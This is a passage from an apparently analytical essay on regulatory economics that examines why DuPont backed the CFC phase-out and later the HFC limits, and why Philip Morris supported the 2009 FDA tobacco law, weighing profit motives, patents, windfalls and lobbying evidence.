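The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 limited CFCs in all the main producing countries at once, as DuPont had asked a year earlier. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their output and use of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then to cut them by 20 percent in 1993 and by 50 percent in 1998. Developing countries had ten years longer. According to Dugoua, the treaty was hard to evade because members would stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed outside, and threatened to refuse products made with CFCs as well. A factory in a country that had not signed therefore could not undercut DuPont in its main markets. The cuts went further than DuPont thought the science required. The company still said publicly that emissions should stop growing but did not yet need to fall.

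### Twenty days in March 1988

In February 1988 three senators wrote to remind DuPont of its 1975 promise to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful. Richard Heckert, by then the chairman, replied on 4 March. The Greenpeace case study *Du Pont* quotes his letter. He stood by the promise but saw no "need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" and said no one could measure how much CFCs had contributed to any change in ozone.

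Later that month an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone had fallen by as much as 3 percent since 1969 over some populated parts of the United States and Europe. The standard models had predicted such losses only for the distant future. Mack McFarland, one of the two DuPont scientists who had reassessed the evidence in 1986, was the panel's only member from industry. He and Joe Steed recommended that DuPont curtail production, and senior managers agreed within a week. On 24 March the company called for a total phase-out. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, DuPont's own analysis now showed that ozone destruction would more than double over the next century even if every country made the treaty's cuts in half the time allowed. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas gave the turn of the century as the target date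 and said the company's position had evolved with the science.

A DuPont spokesman, Dwight Bedsole, later told Congress that "not one time that week" did anyone discuss how the decision would affect the business's finances. Maxwell and Briscoe think the managers were considering more than ozone. They knew the panel's findings would soon bring stricter rules, and the vice-president for external affairs argued that if DuPont waited, another producer would stop making CFCs first and take the credit. An ICI executive called the end of CFCs a foregone conclusion and saw no major shift.

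The new science can explain the date, either directly or through the rules it made likely. Profit can't, because neither the price of CFCs nor the state of the substitutes changed in those twenty days. But profit may explain why the managers needed only a week. DuPont had been moving toward substitutes since 1986, and CFCs were a small part of its business. A company that depended on them would probably have questioned the panel's report more.

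### Profits from scarcity

The treaty's cuts, like a freeze, could raise producers' profits before anyone had a substitute to sell. Suppose a company sells 100 units at a price of 1.00, and each costs 0.80 to make, so it earns 20. A quota then limits it to 80 units. Owners of refrigerators and air conditioners still need coolant, so they bid the price up to 1.30. The company now earns 0.50 on each of 80 units, or 40, double its old profit. A price of 1.05 would have been enough to match the old profit.

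Competing producers can't easily do this on their own, because each would gain by selling more while the others held back. With quotas, the government enforces the restraint for them. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), published three months after the treaty, required everyone who had made, imported or exported the chemicals in 1986 to report the amounts within thirty days. Companies then received free quotas in proportion to those amounts, a form of grandfathering that gave a newcomer with no output in 1986 no claim to a share.

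In August 1988 EPA officials estimated that American producers could make $7.2 billion in added profits from the forced cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. DuPont had about half of the American market, so its share would have been roughly $3.6 billion, or about 200 years of profit at the $18 million a year that Freon earned in its better years. This comparison is crude because the estimate covers many years of sales and may be before tax, but even a tenth of that sum would have transformed the business. Steed said that DuPont expected no windfall. A lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, called it "intolerable" that the companies responsible for the damage should profit from the cure.

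EPA officials also worried that producers would delay the move to substitutes to keep prices high. In the example, if a substitute drew away enough buyers to bring the price back to 1.00, the company's 80 units would earn only 16. If a producer with a large quota was also developing a substitute, its new chemical would therefore compete with its own CFCs. Steed argued the reverse, that fees would slow the development of alternatives.

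The EPA considered charging fees, auctioning the quotas, or requiring recycling. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, warned in 1989 that fees or auctions would probably be challenged in court, and that compliance with the Montreal Protocol could suffer if judges struck down an auction after it had replaced the quotas. It advised Congress to legislate instead. Environmental groups also wanted the government to take CFC producers' windfall from the quotas, and Congress put a tax on CFCs that rose over time.

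A tax of this kind can take back a windfall without raising the price. In the example, a tax of 0.25 a unit leaves the company earning 0.25 on each of its 80 units, or 20 in total, the same as before the quota. Buyers still pay 1.30, the highest price at which all 80 units sell. If the company added the tax to that price, some units would go unsold. Maxwell and Briscoe judge that the real tax captured some of the money DuPont might otherwise have made. DuPont also gave up some voluntarily by holding down its CFC prices at first, saying it wanted to keep its customers for the substitutes.

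### The market for substitutes

That explanation fits where DuPont expected to make its money. *Du Pont* quotes Glas as saying that the world bought $3 billion of CFCs and that, with 70 percent of this about to be "regulated out of existence," there was "a tremendous market potential." That share comes to $2.1 billion a year, before allowing for the higher price of the replacements.

By 1993 DuPont had told its shareholders that it had invested more than $500 million in alternatives to CFCs. It was making them at eight plants in North America, Europe and Asia, including the world's largest factory for HFC-134a, the new coolant for cars and refrigerators, in Corpus Christi, Texas. At the $18 million a year that CFCs had earned, DuPont would have needed 28 years to recover its investment. To return even 10 percent a year, the substitutes had to earn $50 million after tax, nearly three times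 as much as CFCs had, and DuPont could expect that only if the law took the cheaper CFCs off the market.

DuPont spent money on replacements for CFCs well before it earned that money back. Its research spending in this business, relative to sales, had been below the company average and reached it only in 1988, after the treaty. The large plants followed in the early 1990s. By then many of the expected customers had gone elsewhere. Electronics companies had used a CFC to clean circuit boards, and this was the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Instead of waiting for a replacement from DuPont, they switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that left nothing to clean. Makers of spray cans and some foams found alternatives outside the fluorocarbon family. Owners of existing refrigerators and air conditioners also reduced sales of DuPont's new chemicals, because they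 kept using CFCs for longer than the company had planned, and DuPont complained of a slow transition.

Once DuPont had substitutes to sell, it had reason to want CFCs gone sooner. In 1990, governments meeting in London agreed to end production in industrial countries by 2000. The next year, DuPont executives took the latest Arctic measurements to the head of the EPA and urged a faster schedule, and President George H. W. Bush later moved the American deadline to the end of 1995. DuPont was still making CFCs in 1995, and said the government had asked it to do so for people whose equipment ran on them.

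The clearest losers were small manufacturers, especially in developing countries, that could make CFCs but not the more complex replacements. At the London meeting, governments rejected a requirement that companies license their technology. Maxwell and Briscoe describe DuPont, ICI and the other large producers as joint winners, each planning to specialize in certain compounds, which limited competition among them. This only partly fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, because the treaty did much to shut out small firms but did not obviously give DuPont an advantage over ICI, its largest European rival.

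DuPont's total gain from the phase-out is uncertain. An event study would not help measure it because, as Dugoua points out, CFCs were such a small part of DuPont's business that news about them would hardly have moved its share price.

### Patents before and after the treaty

Dugoua's patent counts, which show no sudden release of hidden inventions, also allow an estimate of how much inventing the treaty caused.

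Patenting might have risen after 1987 for reasons unrelated to ozone, so Dugoua compared the fourteen CFC substitutes with a group of other industrial chemicals, air pollutants with no connection to the treaty. Before 1987 the two groups followed parallel trends. Afterwards each substitute appeared in about 21 more American patents a year than expected from the comparison group, an increase of nearly 400 percent over the pre-treaty average of 5.4. The gap became statistically significant in 1989. Patents involving HFC-134a rose from about one a year to about thirty.

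Dugoua's second method gave a much smaller increase, 135 percent. It treated the fourteen substitutes as a single unit, so that a patent naming several of them counted only once, and compared them with a weighted blend of the other chemicals. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than its size. Both estimates also include the effects of everything that followed from the treaty, such as the stricter targets of 1990 and 1992 and the American laws that put them into effect. A patent that mentions a chemical also isn't always about replacing CFCs, and some of the most cited ones concern asthma inhalers.

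Among individual companies, DuPont and Allied, another American producer, patented the most and started earliest. In the weeks after the signing, both applied for patents that other inventors later cited heavily, which suggests that they were ahead on some technologies. But their applications then rose gradually, and most came after 1989. DuPont seems to have had an initial lead of perhaps a year or two, but it still had to compete to develop the technology.

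Of the 566 companies that patented something on CFC substitutes after 1987, 87 percent had never done so before, and these newcomers produced 43 percent of the patents. Many of the new patents covered lubricants, foams and cleaning methods that used the chemicals, and their inventors were more likely to be DuPont's customers than competing refrigerant makers.

### What moved DuPont

Although Maxwell and Briscoe stress DuPont's commercial motive, they think political pressure and the science were also necessary for the agreement. Parson and Falkner put more weight on the science and on the threat of regulation. Part of Parson's case, as Dugoua summarizes it, is that a company could not perfect a substitute in secret, because it had to test the chemical with its customers, in their machines and factories.

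The patent evidence supports Parson on what DuPont had developed by 1987. It is weaker evidence of what DuPont wanted, since a company can support a rule because it expects to win the competition that the rule will start. Maxwell and Briscoe's explanation requires only that DuPont expected this.

Almost anything DuPont did could be explained as doing what was best for its shareholders. Had it raised its CFC prices in 1988, that would have looked like profit-seeking, but so does holding them down to keep customers. Cases where the environmental argument and the company's interest favored different actions are more informative, and the best of them concerns HCFCs.

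DuPont planned to meet as much as 40 percent of future CFC demand with HCFCs, which still do some damage to ozone. In 1990 environmental groups asked Congress to ban many HCFCs. Bedsole told the legislators to "be sceptical" of claims that other technologies could soon do every job. DuPont also said that even the prospect of a ban would discourage investment, and that without HCFCs many users would stay with CFCs for longer. Congress limited HCFCs anyway and required an eventual phase-out of HCFC-22, the most widely used. By 1991 DuPont accepted controls on the most harmful HCFCs but kept defending others, such as HCFC-123, whose effect on ozone is less than 2 percent of CFC-12's.

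*Du Pont* treats this as the last stage of a strategy to "dominate" the market for replacements and dump old products on poorer countries. It notes that the treaty then let developing countries use CFCs until 2010 and HCFCs until 2040, and that DuPont promised in a 1992 advertisement to stop selling CFCs only in the United States and "other developed countries." The criticism of the schedule is fair, since it left producers a long market for chemicals they already knew to be harmful. But the criticism of HCFCs as a temporary measure is less fair, because a refrigerator that ran on an HCFC in 1992 did far less harm than one that ran on a CFC, and for some uses nothing else was ready.

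DuPont's later conduct is harder to defend as purely concern for the transition. In *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D* (2007), DuPont's McFarland told Congress that governments should end HCFCs sooner, in rich and poor countries alike. His reasons were sound. Under the existing schedule, developing countries could increase their use without limit until 2015, and making HCFC-22 releases a by-product that warms the climate 11,700 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. But by then DuPont also sold refrigerants for converting equipment that ran on HCFC-22, and it had defended HCFCs earlier, when it was preparing to sell them. It had a respectable environmental argument both times, but each position also suited its product line.

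### The next chemicals: HFCs and HFOs

The replacements for HCFCs provide a second test involving some of the same companies. HFCs don't harm ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. HFC-134a warms the climate 1,430 times as much as an equal weight of carbon dioxide. Chemistry World reported that the European Union decided in 2006 to phase it out of air conditioning in new car models by 2011 and in all new cars by 2017. DuPont announced the same year that it had found alternatives. Carmakers came to use one of them, HFO-1234yf, which belongs to a newer family called HFOs and has a warming effect more than 99 percent lower than that of HFC-134a. DuPont developed it with Honeywell, Allied's successor by merger.

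In his 2007 testimony, McFarland also asked for a cap on HFCs, measured by their effect on the climate, and suggested special treatment for chemicals with a low climate effect. DuPont later supported a proposal by the United States, Canada and Mexico to bring HFCs under the Montreal Protocol. *The Montreal Protocol and Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*, a presentation by McFarland from about 2013, makes the case for the proposal and includes a table that pairs each major HFC with a DuPont product that could replace it.

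This case is much closer to the popular story about DuPont than the CFC case is. The company had a patented, branded replacement before it asked governments to limit the old chemical worldwide. But the type of rule it asked for counts somewhat in its favor, because a cap on total warming effect lets buyers choose any coolant that meets it, unlike the scrubber requirement of 1977, which dictated the equipment. Another table in the same presentation lists alternatives from other suppliers, including carbon dioxide and hydrocarbons, which no chemical company can patent as substances. DuPont also sold HFCs, so the cap would have cost it some business.

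Rivals objected mainly to the patents and the partnership. Arkema, the successor to DuPont's old French competitor Atochem, complained to the European Commission, as did the Mexican producer Mexichem and the European carmakers' association. The Commission took the preliminary view that the two companies' 2010 production agreements might have limited the supply and technical development of HFO-1234yf (*Commission sends Statement of Objections to Honeywell and DuPont*, 2014). Honeywell (2014) replied that the two had shared an expensive and risky project and would otherwise have missed the 2017 deadline. DuPont (2014) said the case had "no basis in law or fact."

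The Commission never ruled on the question. According to the Cooling Post's *EC ends R1234yf antitrust investigation*, it closed the case in 2017 after all three complainants had withdrawn. By then, Arkema had filed a new complaint against Honeywell alone. PYMNTS reported that Arkema asked for a license to the patents on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. The complaints don't prove abuse, but they show how valuable competitors thought the patents were once the law had made carmakers buy a new coolant. Chemours, which took over DuPont's refrigerants in 2015, still enforces its patents. In October 2026 it obtained injunctions against four exhibitors at a German trade fair over its patents on blends that contain HFO-1234yf.

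The United States limited HFCs in December 2020 with the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which Honeywell and Chemours both supported. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2021) describes a design much like that of 1987. Producers and importers need tradable allowances, and the total falls by 85 percent by 2036. The starting level is based mainly on average American output and use of HFCs from 2011 to 2013, according to AHRI (2023), an association of equipment manufacturers. The program survived a challenge to the EPA's authority in June 2026, when the Supreme Court let stand a ruling in the agency's favor (Kurt 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*).

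The act also lets the EPA set dates after which buyers may not install new equipment that uses certain HFCs. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed to postpone some of these dates, and in May 2026 it gave supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses five or six more years. Chemnick (2026), in *EPA’s HFC delay tests Trump’s made in America agenda*, reports that the agency expected savings of $976 million by 2050 but did not count the losses of manufacturers that had prepared for the earlier dates. Solstice Advanced Materials, the former Honeywell business that makes HFOs, had asked the EPA to preserve the requirements "as much as possible" and proposed shorter extensions for food retailers. The Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, the renamed lobby that DuPont helped organize in 1980 to fight limits on CFCs, also objected. Its director, John Hurst, said the delay was "rewarding the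 companies that did not invest."

The theory would predict Solstice's position, because the company has patents on the replacement. But companies without such patents took the same position. Hillphoenix, which makes supermarket refrigeration that runs on carbon dioxide, had tripled the workforce at a factory in Georgia to be ready for the original dates. The equipment maker Lennox warned that it would be left with millions of dollars' worth of unusable materials. These companies had already spent money in reliance on a rule, so they would lose if it were withdrawn, even if they had no part in asking for it.

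The lawsuits that followed put environmentalists and manufacturers on the same side again. Both had already challenged the delay by July, according to Chemnick (2026) in *California sues EPA over delayed climate-friendly coolant rule*. HARDI (2026), a group of equipment distributors, announced with two contractors' associations that it would contest parts of the rule. Nineteen state attorneys general and the NRDC also sued, according to Gray (2026) in *EPA Faces New Lawsuits Over HFC Refrigerant Rule Rollback*. However, McKenna (2026) reports in *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* that one manufacturer, Alta Refrigeration, also from Georgia, sued because the EPA had not relaxed the rules enough. Yandle expected the firms that benefit from a rule to make repeal very difficult. They have not prevented this delay so far, perhaps because grocers, who buy the equipment, had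 a large and obvious interest in the delay.

### The recovery of the ozone layer

World production and use of CFCs fell by more than 80 percent within a decade of the treaty. INSEAD's business-school case *DuPont's Choice* (2026) says the 1988 decision contributed to the healing of the ozone layer that scientists documented about thirty years later. The case still includes a question for students about whether DuPont should have acted sooner.

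Economists have questioned how much of this the treaty achieved. Scott Barrett argued in 1994 that countries join environmental agreements in large numbers only when the cuts are so cheap that they would have made most of them anyway, and the Montreal Protocol became the standard example. Dugoua answers that the 1987 cuts were modest but binding, which gave companies a reason to work on substitutes. That work lowered the expected cost of further cuts, so governments could agree in 1990 and 1992 to a complete ban that they had thought too expensive in 1987. The timing of the patents fits this account better than it fits the idea that the substitutes were ready before the treaty.

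DuPont's profits look small compared with the benefits of the phase-out. In 1988 the EPA expected the cuts to cost up to $40 billion over a century and to prevent 3.7 million deaths from skin cancer by 2075, or about $11,000 per life saved. If producers had kept the whole $7.2 billion windfall, buyers would have paid them another $2,000 or so per life. These are forecasts, but they would have to be very wrong for the windfall to make the rule not worth its cost. The windfall moved money from buyers to producers but added no chlorine to the air, and Congress could tax part of it away without weakening the treaty. DuPont's defense of HCFCs was more serious for the public because the company's profit depended on selling a chemical that still destroyed ozone, and taxing that profit would not have repaired the damage.

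## Why Philip Morris backed federal tobacco regulation, 1998 to 2009

Unlike DuPont, which hoped to sell something better in place of CFCs, Philip Morris had nothing to replace the cigarette, and at first it fought federal regulation. In August 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices in the United States, claimed authority over cigarettes because they deliver nicotine, an addictive drug, and issued a rule to restrict the sale and advertising of tobacco to minors. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled for them. By law the FDA could approve only safe and effective products, so it would have had to ban cigarettes, and the Court found that Congress had never intended that.

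After the ruling, only a new law could give the FDA power over tobacco, and Philip Morris soon announced that it wanted one. The company made about half the cigarettes sold in the United States, including Marlboro, the leading brand. Its largest competitors came to oppose the bill it supported. President Obama signed the bill in June 2009 as the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act.

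### What the company's own papers show

Lawsuits have made Philip Morris's motives easier to study than DuPont's. In the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, which ended suits by 46 states, the big cigarette companies accepted limits on advertising and agreed to release internal documents. One of those documents is a 23-page memo that Mark Berlind, a company lawyer, wrote in October 1998. Anne Landman, a critic of the company who wrote for the website PR Watch, has published long extracts from it.

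Berlind compared cigarettes with guns, alcohol, gambling and fatty foods, and found that the government mostly made sure people knew the risks of these and then let them choose. He recommended that Philip Morris seek a similar law for cigarettes, under which the FDA would keep smokers informed and check that manufacturers did not make smoking more dangerous. He warned that regulation under the agency's existing powers "could ultimately lead to a new Prohibition." Philip Morris would have had this reason to want a new law even if it had no competitors.

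*Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) is the most thorough study of the documents. In the summer of 2004, McDaniel and Malone searched an online archive for Philip Morris papers written since October 1998, starting with the terms "FDA," "regulatory strategy" and "societal alignment" and adding new ones as they read. They found more than 18,000 documents and judged about 3,000 relevant, most of them from 2000 and 2001.

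They concluded that Philip Morris wanted regulation mainly to repair its public image. Its bad reputation was hurting its share price, its political influence and its employees' morale. In March 2001 Steven Parrish, the senior vice president for corporate affairs, told the board that regulation was part of a larger plan, called Societal Alignment, to make people see Philip Morris as a normal, legitimate company. A poll that month found that 50 percent of adults had an unfavorable view of the company, but only 35 percent did after learning that it supported FDA regulation.

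The search may have exaggerated the importance of image, since one of its three starting terms was the name of the image plan. It would have been less likely to find papers by marketing staff about Marlboro's competitors. But Parrish's speech to the board is better evidence than a press release, because he had little reason to mislead his own directors.

Predictability is harder to assess as a motive because it was also a slogan. The company said publicly in June 2000 that it would benefit from knowing the rules. Before publishing its detailed proposal, it tested possible explanations on twelve focus groups, which found business reasons more believable than moral ones. An internal memo then listed "stability, predictability and uniformity" among the core messages. The company may well have wanted predictability, but it stressed this motive because people would believe it.

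Philip Morris also thought that some regulation was inevitable. Landman's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing for FDA Regulation* quotes a 1995 company report that concluded "it's better to shape the agenda than to stand pat and fight." In 2001 Republicans controlled Congress, and executives expected milder terms from them than from a future Democratic majority.

The company's concern about lawsuits limited which regulation it would accept. A 1965 law stopped states from requiring their own warning labels, and courts had interpreted it as also blocking some damages claims by smokers. When a senator's staff drafted an FDA bill that would have repealed this protection, the company's chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, told them the company would "do everything in our power to kill this bill." Philip Morris also cited its support for regulation as proof that it had changed when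 it defended itself against a federal racketeering suit.

In the documents that McDaniel and Malone describe, Philip Morris mostly treated its competitors as political cover. A company lawyer told a congressman that "it's actually a good thing for the other companies to be opposed," because their opposition would keep the bill from looking pro-tobacco. In a March 2001 memo quoted in Roll Call's *How Philip Morris, Tobacco Foes Tied the Knot* (2004), a consultant wrote that the company had "a chance to distinguish itself from its competitors as a good corporate citizen," and neither passage concerns taking competitors' customers.

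Journalists gave market share more weight. Convenience Store News' *Philip Morris Touts FDA Regulation of Cigarettes*, which summarizes a 2003 Wall Street Journal article, reports that some executives wondered whether regulation might "solidify the dominance of the company over its rivals." The documents contain almost nothing on this point, but that is only weak evidence against it. After 1998 executives knew that outsiders might read their papers, and a lawyer would have advised them not to write down a plan to suppress competition.

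### Bargaining with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids

Philip Morris published its proposal in the spring of 2001. Matthew Myers, president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a leading anti-smoking lobby, rejected it within weeks. Myers (2001) explained in *Campaign Opposes Philip Morris' Cynical FDA Proposal* that, under the proposal, the FDA could have forbidden an added ingredient only if it made cigarettes more dangerous than those already on sale. The FDA could not have ordered companies to remove poisons that occur naturally in tobacco, even when the companies knew how to do so.

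That November Parrish wrote to Scott Ballin, an anti-smoking advocate formerly of the American Heart Association, that Philip Morris wanted to talk. The company also had to win over tobacco farmers. When Scruggs visited a Kentucky warehouse in 2002, some farmers there were wearing caps that Philip Morris had given them a few years earlier, with the slogan "Keep FDA off the Farm!" The company's allies eventually tied the FDA bill to a $10 billion payment that the farmers wanted in return for ending an old subsidy program.

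Talks led by Senator Judd Gregg collapsed in fall 2003. Philip Morris blamed a last-minute demand that the FDA have the power to ban cigarettes. Myers (2003), in *Tobacco Bill Negotiations Failed Due to Loopholes Sought by Tobacco Industry*, called this explanation "completely false." Health groups had offered to let only Congress ban cigarettes, he wrote, but the draft contained vaguer wording that companies could have used in court against any order to remove a harmful substance. Convenience Store News reported that Gregg's draft forbade changes that would "directly or indirectly" ban cigarettes, which supports Myers's account.

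Another senator, Mike DeWine, then restarted the talks. Most health groups refused to negotiate with Philip Morris, which was then fighting the Justice Department in court. The Campaign agreed to negotiate and didn't tell its allies. According to Roll Call, neither side wanted to telephone the other, so intermediaries set up the calls. Philip Morris dropped its opposition to the FDA's 1996 rule on youth marketing. The Campaign accepted that only Congress could ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero. The limit on nicotine was probably the larger concession, because the Campaign had already offered to leave a ban to Congress, and Gregg's draft would have let the FDA eliminate nicotine.

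The bill that came out of these talks failed in 2004. McDaniel and Malone thought that Philip Morris had probably expected this, and that being linked with respected health groups might matter as much to the company as passing the bill. But the company also wanted the law, since it kept lobbying until the bill passed in 2009. By then Philip Morris had given up much of what it asked for in 2001.

| Issue | What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | What the 2009 Act did |
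|---|---|---|
| Banning cigarettes | No FDA power to do so | No FDA power to do so |
| Nicotine | No complete removal | FDA may reduce it, but not to zero |
| Other changes to cigarettes | None that spoil the taste for smokers | Allowed if they protect public health |
| Warnings | Text only, on a quarter of the pack | Pictures and text, on half of the pack |
| Words such as "light" | Still allowed | Forbidden without FDA approval |
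| Safer products | Judged by the benefit to individual smokers | Judged by the effect on the whole population |
| Advertising | Only the limits of the 1998 settlement | The 1996 rule, and FDA power to add more |

### Opponents in the industry and among health groups

R.J. Reynolds, the second-largest manufacturer and the maker of Camel, called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act." Reynolds and Lorillard, the third-largest, together had about 38 percent of the market. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) suggests that they feared tight limits on marketing because smokers who saw fewer advertisements would choose the brand they knew best. Lorillard also worried that the FDA might eventually ban ordinary cigarettes, and it wanted advertising rules no stricter than the 1998 ones.

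Both companies said they accepted reasonable regulation. But they also sold cigarettes, so they would have had reason to fight a strong law even if it had burdened every manufacturer equally. Complaining to Congress about Marlboro was more respectable than arguing that the law would hurt their own sales.

Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, spent more on lobbying than the rest of the tobacco industry combined. According to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'* (2009), it accounted for $83 million of the $155 million the industry had spent since 2003. These sums cover lobbying on every subject, but they are hard to reconcile with President Obama's claim, when he signed the tobacco bill, that Congress had defeated the tobacco lobby.

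Health groups split as well. More than 1,000 public health, religious and educational organizations supported the bill, but the American Association of Public Health Physicians opposed it. In May 2008 the National African American Tobacco Prevention Network became the first member to leave the Campaign's coalition, according to the blog post *NAATPN Withdraws Support for FDA Tobacco Legislation* (2008). The network's main objection was that the bill spared menthol cigarettes.

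Philip Morris had wanted such a split. In a plan that Landman dates to 1996, the company proposed working with moderate anti-smoking groups and trying to "enhance internal conflicts that already exist" among its opponents. The plan doesn't prove that the company entered the talks to divide them. Health groups already disagreed over whether to bargain with cigarette companies, and they would have argued about this bill whatever Philip Morris intended.

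### Whom each clause favored

The advertising limits favored Marlboro because a small brand needs advertising to win smokers away from a famous one. The Act brought back the 1996 rule, which ended brand sponsorship of sports and concerts, banned outdoor advertisements near schools, and allowed only black text on white in magazines with many young readers. In *Regulating Tobacco May Benefit Cigarette Giant Philip Morris* (Higgins, 2009), Reynolds spokeswoman Maura Payne said that if companies can't reach customers, "whatever trend is in place is likely to stay in place." However, the 1998 settlement had already imposed some of these limits, and the Supreme Court had struck down a state's ban on advertising near schools. The Act also restored states' power to restrict cigarette marketing, which could hurt any brand.

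The Act exempted every product on the market on February 15, 2007, from the FDA's new approval process. The exemption protected all established brands, including Camel and Newport as well as Marlboro, from new competitors. The sponsors had introduced the bill in the 110th Congress on that date, and SourceWatch's *FDA regulation of tobacco legislation* reports that Altria's lobbyists were handing out summaries of the bill before then. Some exemption was unavoidable because no ordinary cigarette could pass a public health test, so applying the test to all of them would have amounted to a ban. An early date also kept companies from rushing out new products while Congress debated, though the cigarettes it exempted were no safer than later ones.

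Anything newer needed FDA approval unless the agency found it "substantially equivalent" to an existing product or only a minor modification of one. For the first 21 months, a company could sell a new product as soon as it filed a claim of equivalence. The review favored the market leader, because challengers need new products more than the leader does. It also had an obvious health purpose, since the public gains nothing from more kinds of cigarettes.

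The rule on reduced-risk claims had mixed effects. Before a company could advertise a product as safer or use words such as "light," it had to show the FDA that doing so would benefit the population as a whole, including people who might otherwise quit or never start. The history of light cigarettes justified this, since smokers had switched to them for their health, then inhaled more deeply and took in as much nicotine as before. Philip Morris had wanted to keep the word "light" and have an easier test. But the rule also made it hard for makers of smokeless tobacco to tell smokers that it is less dangerous than smoking. That protected cigarettes in general, though by 2009 Altria had bought the leading smokeless company, so the rule would also hurt part of its own business.

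Philip Morris insisted on the menthol exemption, which is often cited as a gift to the company. The Act banned every other flavor, including fruit and candy, but menthol cigarettes made up more than a quarter of a $70 billion market. More than three-quarters of African American smokers used them, and seven former health secretaries asked Congress to ban them too. The exemption protected Philip Morris's own menthol sales, but it also protected Newport, the top-selling menthol brand and the main product of Lorillard, a rival that was lobbying against the bill. If Philip Morris had wanted above all to hurt its competitors, it would have let Congress ban menthol.

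The fees did not favor large companies either, because manufacturers pay for the FDA's work in proportion to their market share. If the agency needs $100 million a year, a company with 51 percent of the market pays $51 million and one with 1 percent pays $1 million, which is the same amount per pack. If ten companies had instead paid $10 million each, the small one would have paid ten times as much per pack as under the proportional fee, and the large one about a fifth as much. The proportional fee does take up a larger share of the price of cheap cigarettes.

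By 2003 Philip Morris was losing business to discount brands such as Bronco and Roger. The Act required every manufacturer to register, disclose its ingredients and accept an inspection every two years. Part of the cost of complying is the same for a small factory as for a large one, so these duties may have burdened discount brands more than the clauses that drew most of the attention did.

The limits on the FDA's power protected the whole industry. The agency could not ban all cigarettes, eliminate nicotine or require a prescription. But it could reduce nicotine to a very low level, and the final text omitted a clause in some earlier bills against making cigarettes unacceptable to adult smokers. In *Compromise or Capitulation?* (2009), Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, who were among the Act's harshest critics, did not think these limits gave the industry a fundamental advantage. They objected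 more to the industry's three nonvoting seats on the FDA's scientific committee and to a requirement that the agency consider whether a rule would create a black market. They expected companies to use that requirement in lawsuits.

### Protection for Marlboro, or a price worth paying

Michael Siegel, a Boston University professor who had long worked against smoking, thought the Campaign should never have entered the talks. "You don't negotiate with the enemy," he told Roll Call. A post on his blog, *New Study Shows Proposed FDA Legislation is Philip Morris' Dream Come True* (2005), publicized *Philip Morris' FDA Gambit* (2005), an article by the political scientist Michael Givel. The article compared the bill with Philip Morris's stated principles and found it compatible with almost all of them. The principles were broad, however, so a bill could respect adults' right to smoke, as the company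 asked, and still require a picture of diseased lungs on half of every pack.

Joel Nitzkin of the public health physicians' association made the most detailed case against the Act in Democracy Now!'s *Up in Smoke*. He said that every limit on marketing, apart from the picture warnings the Senate had added, was either already in the 1998 settlement or one the Supreme Court had rejected. He also argued that removing the forty most prominent carcinogens from smoke would cut the risk of cancer by only 1 or 2 percent, because the main danger comes from burning the tobacco. If he was right about marketing, the advertising clause could not have done much to protect Marlboro, contrary to Reynolds's claim. This would not weaken the separate charge that the Act kept out new and less harmful products.

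Critics also relied on what Landman called practically an axiom, that whatever helps Philip Morris's profits is bad for public health. But the company could also profit from a law that reduced smoking, if the law hurt its competitors' sales more than its own or prevented a harsher law. Glantz and colleagues themselves wrote that even a perfect law would help Philip Morris, because any strict regulation tends to preserve the market leader's position. If so, one can't tell from the company's gain whether the law was good or bad.

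Vince Willmore, the Campaign's spokesman, conceded to Higgins that the bill might strengthen Philip Morris, though he called any prediction about market shares speculative. "What's important is that we shrink the total market for tobacco products," he said. Smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year, so a law that prevented even 1 percent of those deaths would save 4,000 people annually. In *President to Sign Historic Legislation* (2009), ACS CAN, the advocacy arm of the American Cancer Society, stressed the new warnings, ingredient disclosure and the ban on candy flavors, and pointed out that 1,000 children became addicted every day.

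The dispute was mostly about whether Congress could have passed a stronger law, since few critics would have preferred none. The Campaign had watched tobacco bills fail for a decade and concluded that it needed Philip Morris's support. Glantz and colleagues replied that the Campaign had made its bargain when Republicans seemed likely to hold power for years, and should have asked for more after the 2008 election. The House passed the bill by 298 votes to 112 in April 2009, which suggests that a stronger bill could also have passed. But some members may have voted yes because the largest cigarette company supported the bill.

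### The five questions applied to Philip Morris

In 2009 Philip Morris could reasonably expect to gain on its rivals. The limits on advertising and new products favored the leading brand, while the menthol exemption and the fees gave it no advantage. Even a small gain could justify the lobbying, since one percentage point of a $70 billion market is worth $700 million a year in sales, more than eight times what Altria spent on all its lobbying in six years. An Altria spokesman denied that the bill would favor any company, a claim that could be tested only against market results after 2009.

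The rivals' opposition supports the idea that they expected the law to put them at a disadvantage. This evidence would be stronger if they had been willing to accept an equally strict law without the clauses that helped Marlboro. Lorillard's objection to the FDA's power over the tobacco leaf itself suggests that it would have opposed such a law too, since that power threatened Philip Morris just as much.

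The timing of Philip Morris's policy change fits fear of regulation better than a new commercial advantage. The company was planning for unavoidable restrictions in 1995, and it changed its policy between 1998 and 2000, after the FDA, the states and the Senate had all tried to impose rules. It already led the market when it sued to stop the FDA, so that advantage was not new. But Philip Morris may have learned from the 1998 settlement that advertising limits could help it. It had resisted the states' limits, and by 2003 they were helping to keep other brands from taking Marlboro's customers.

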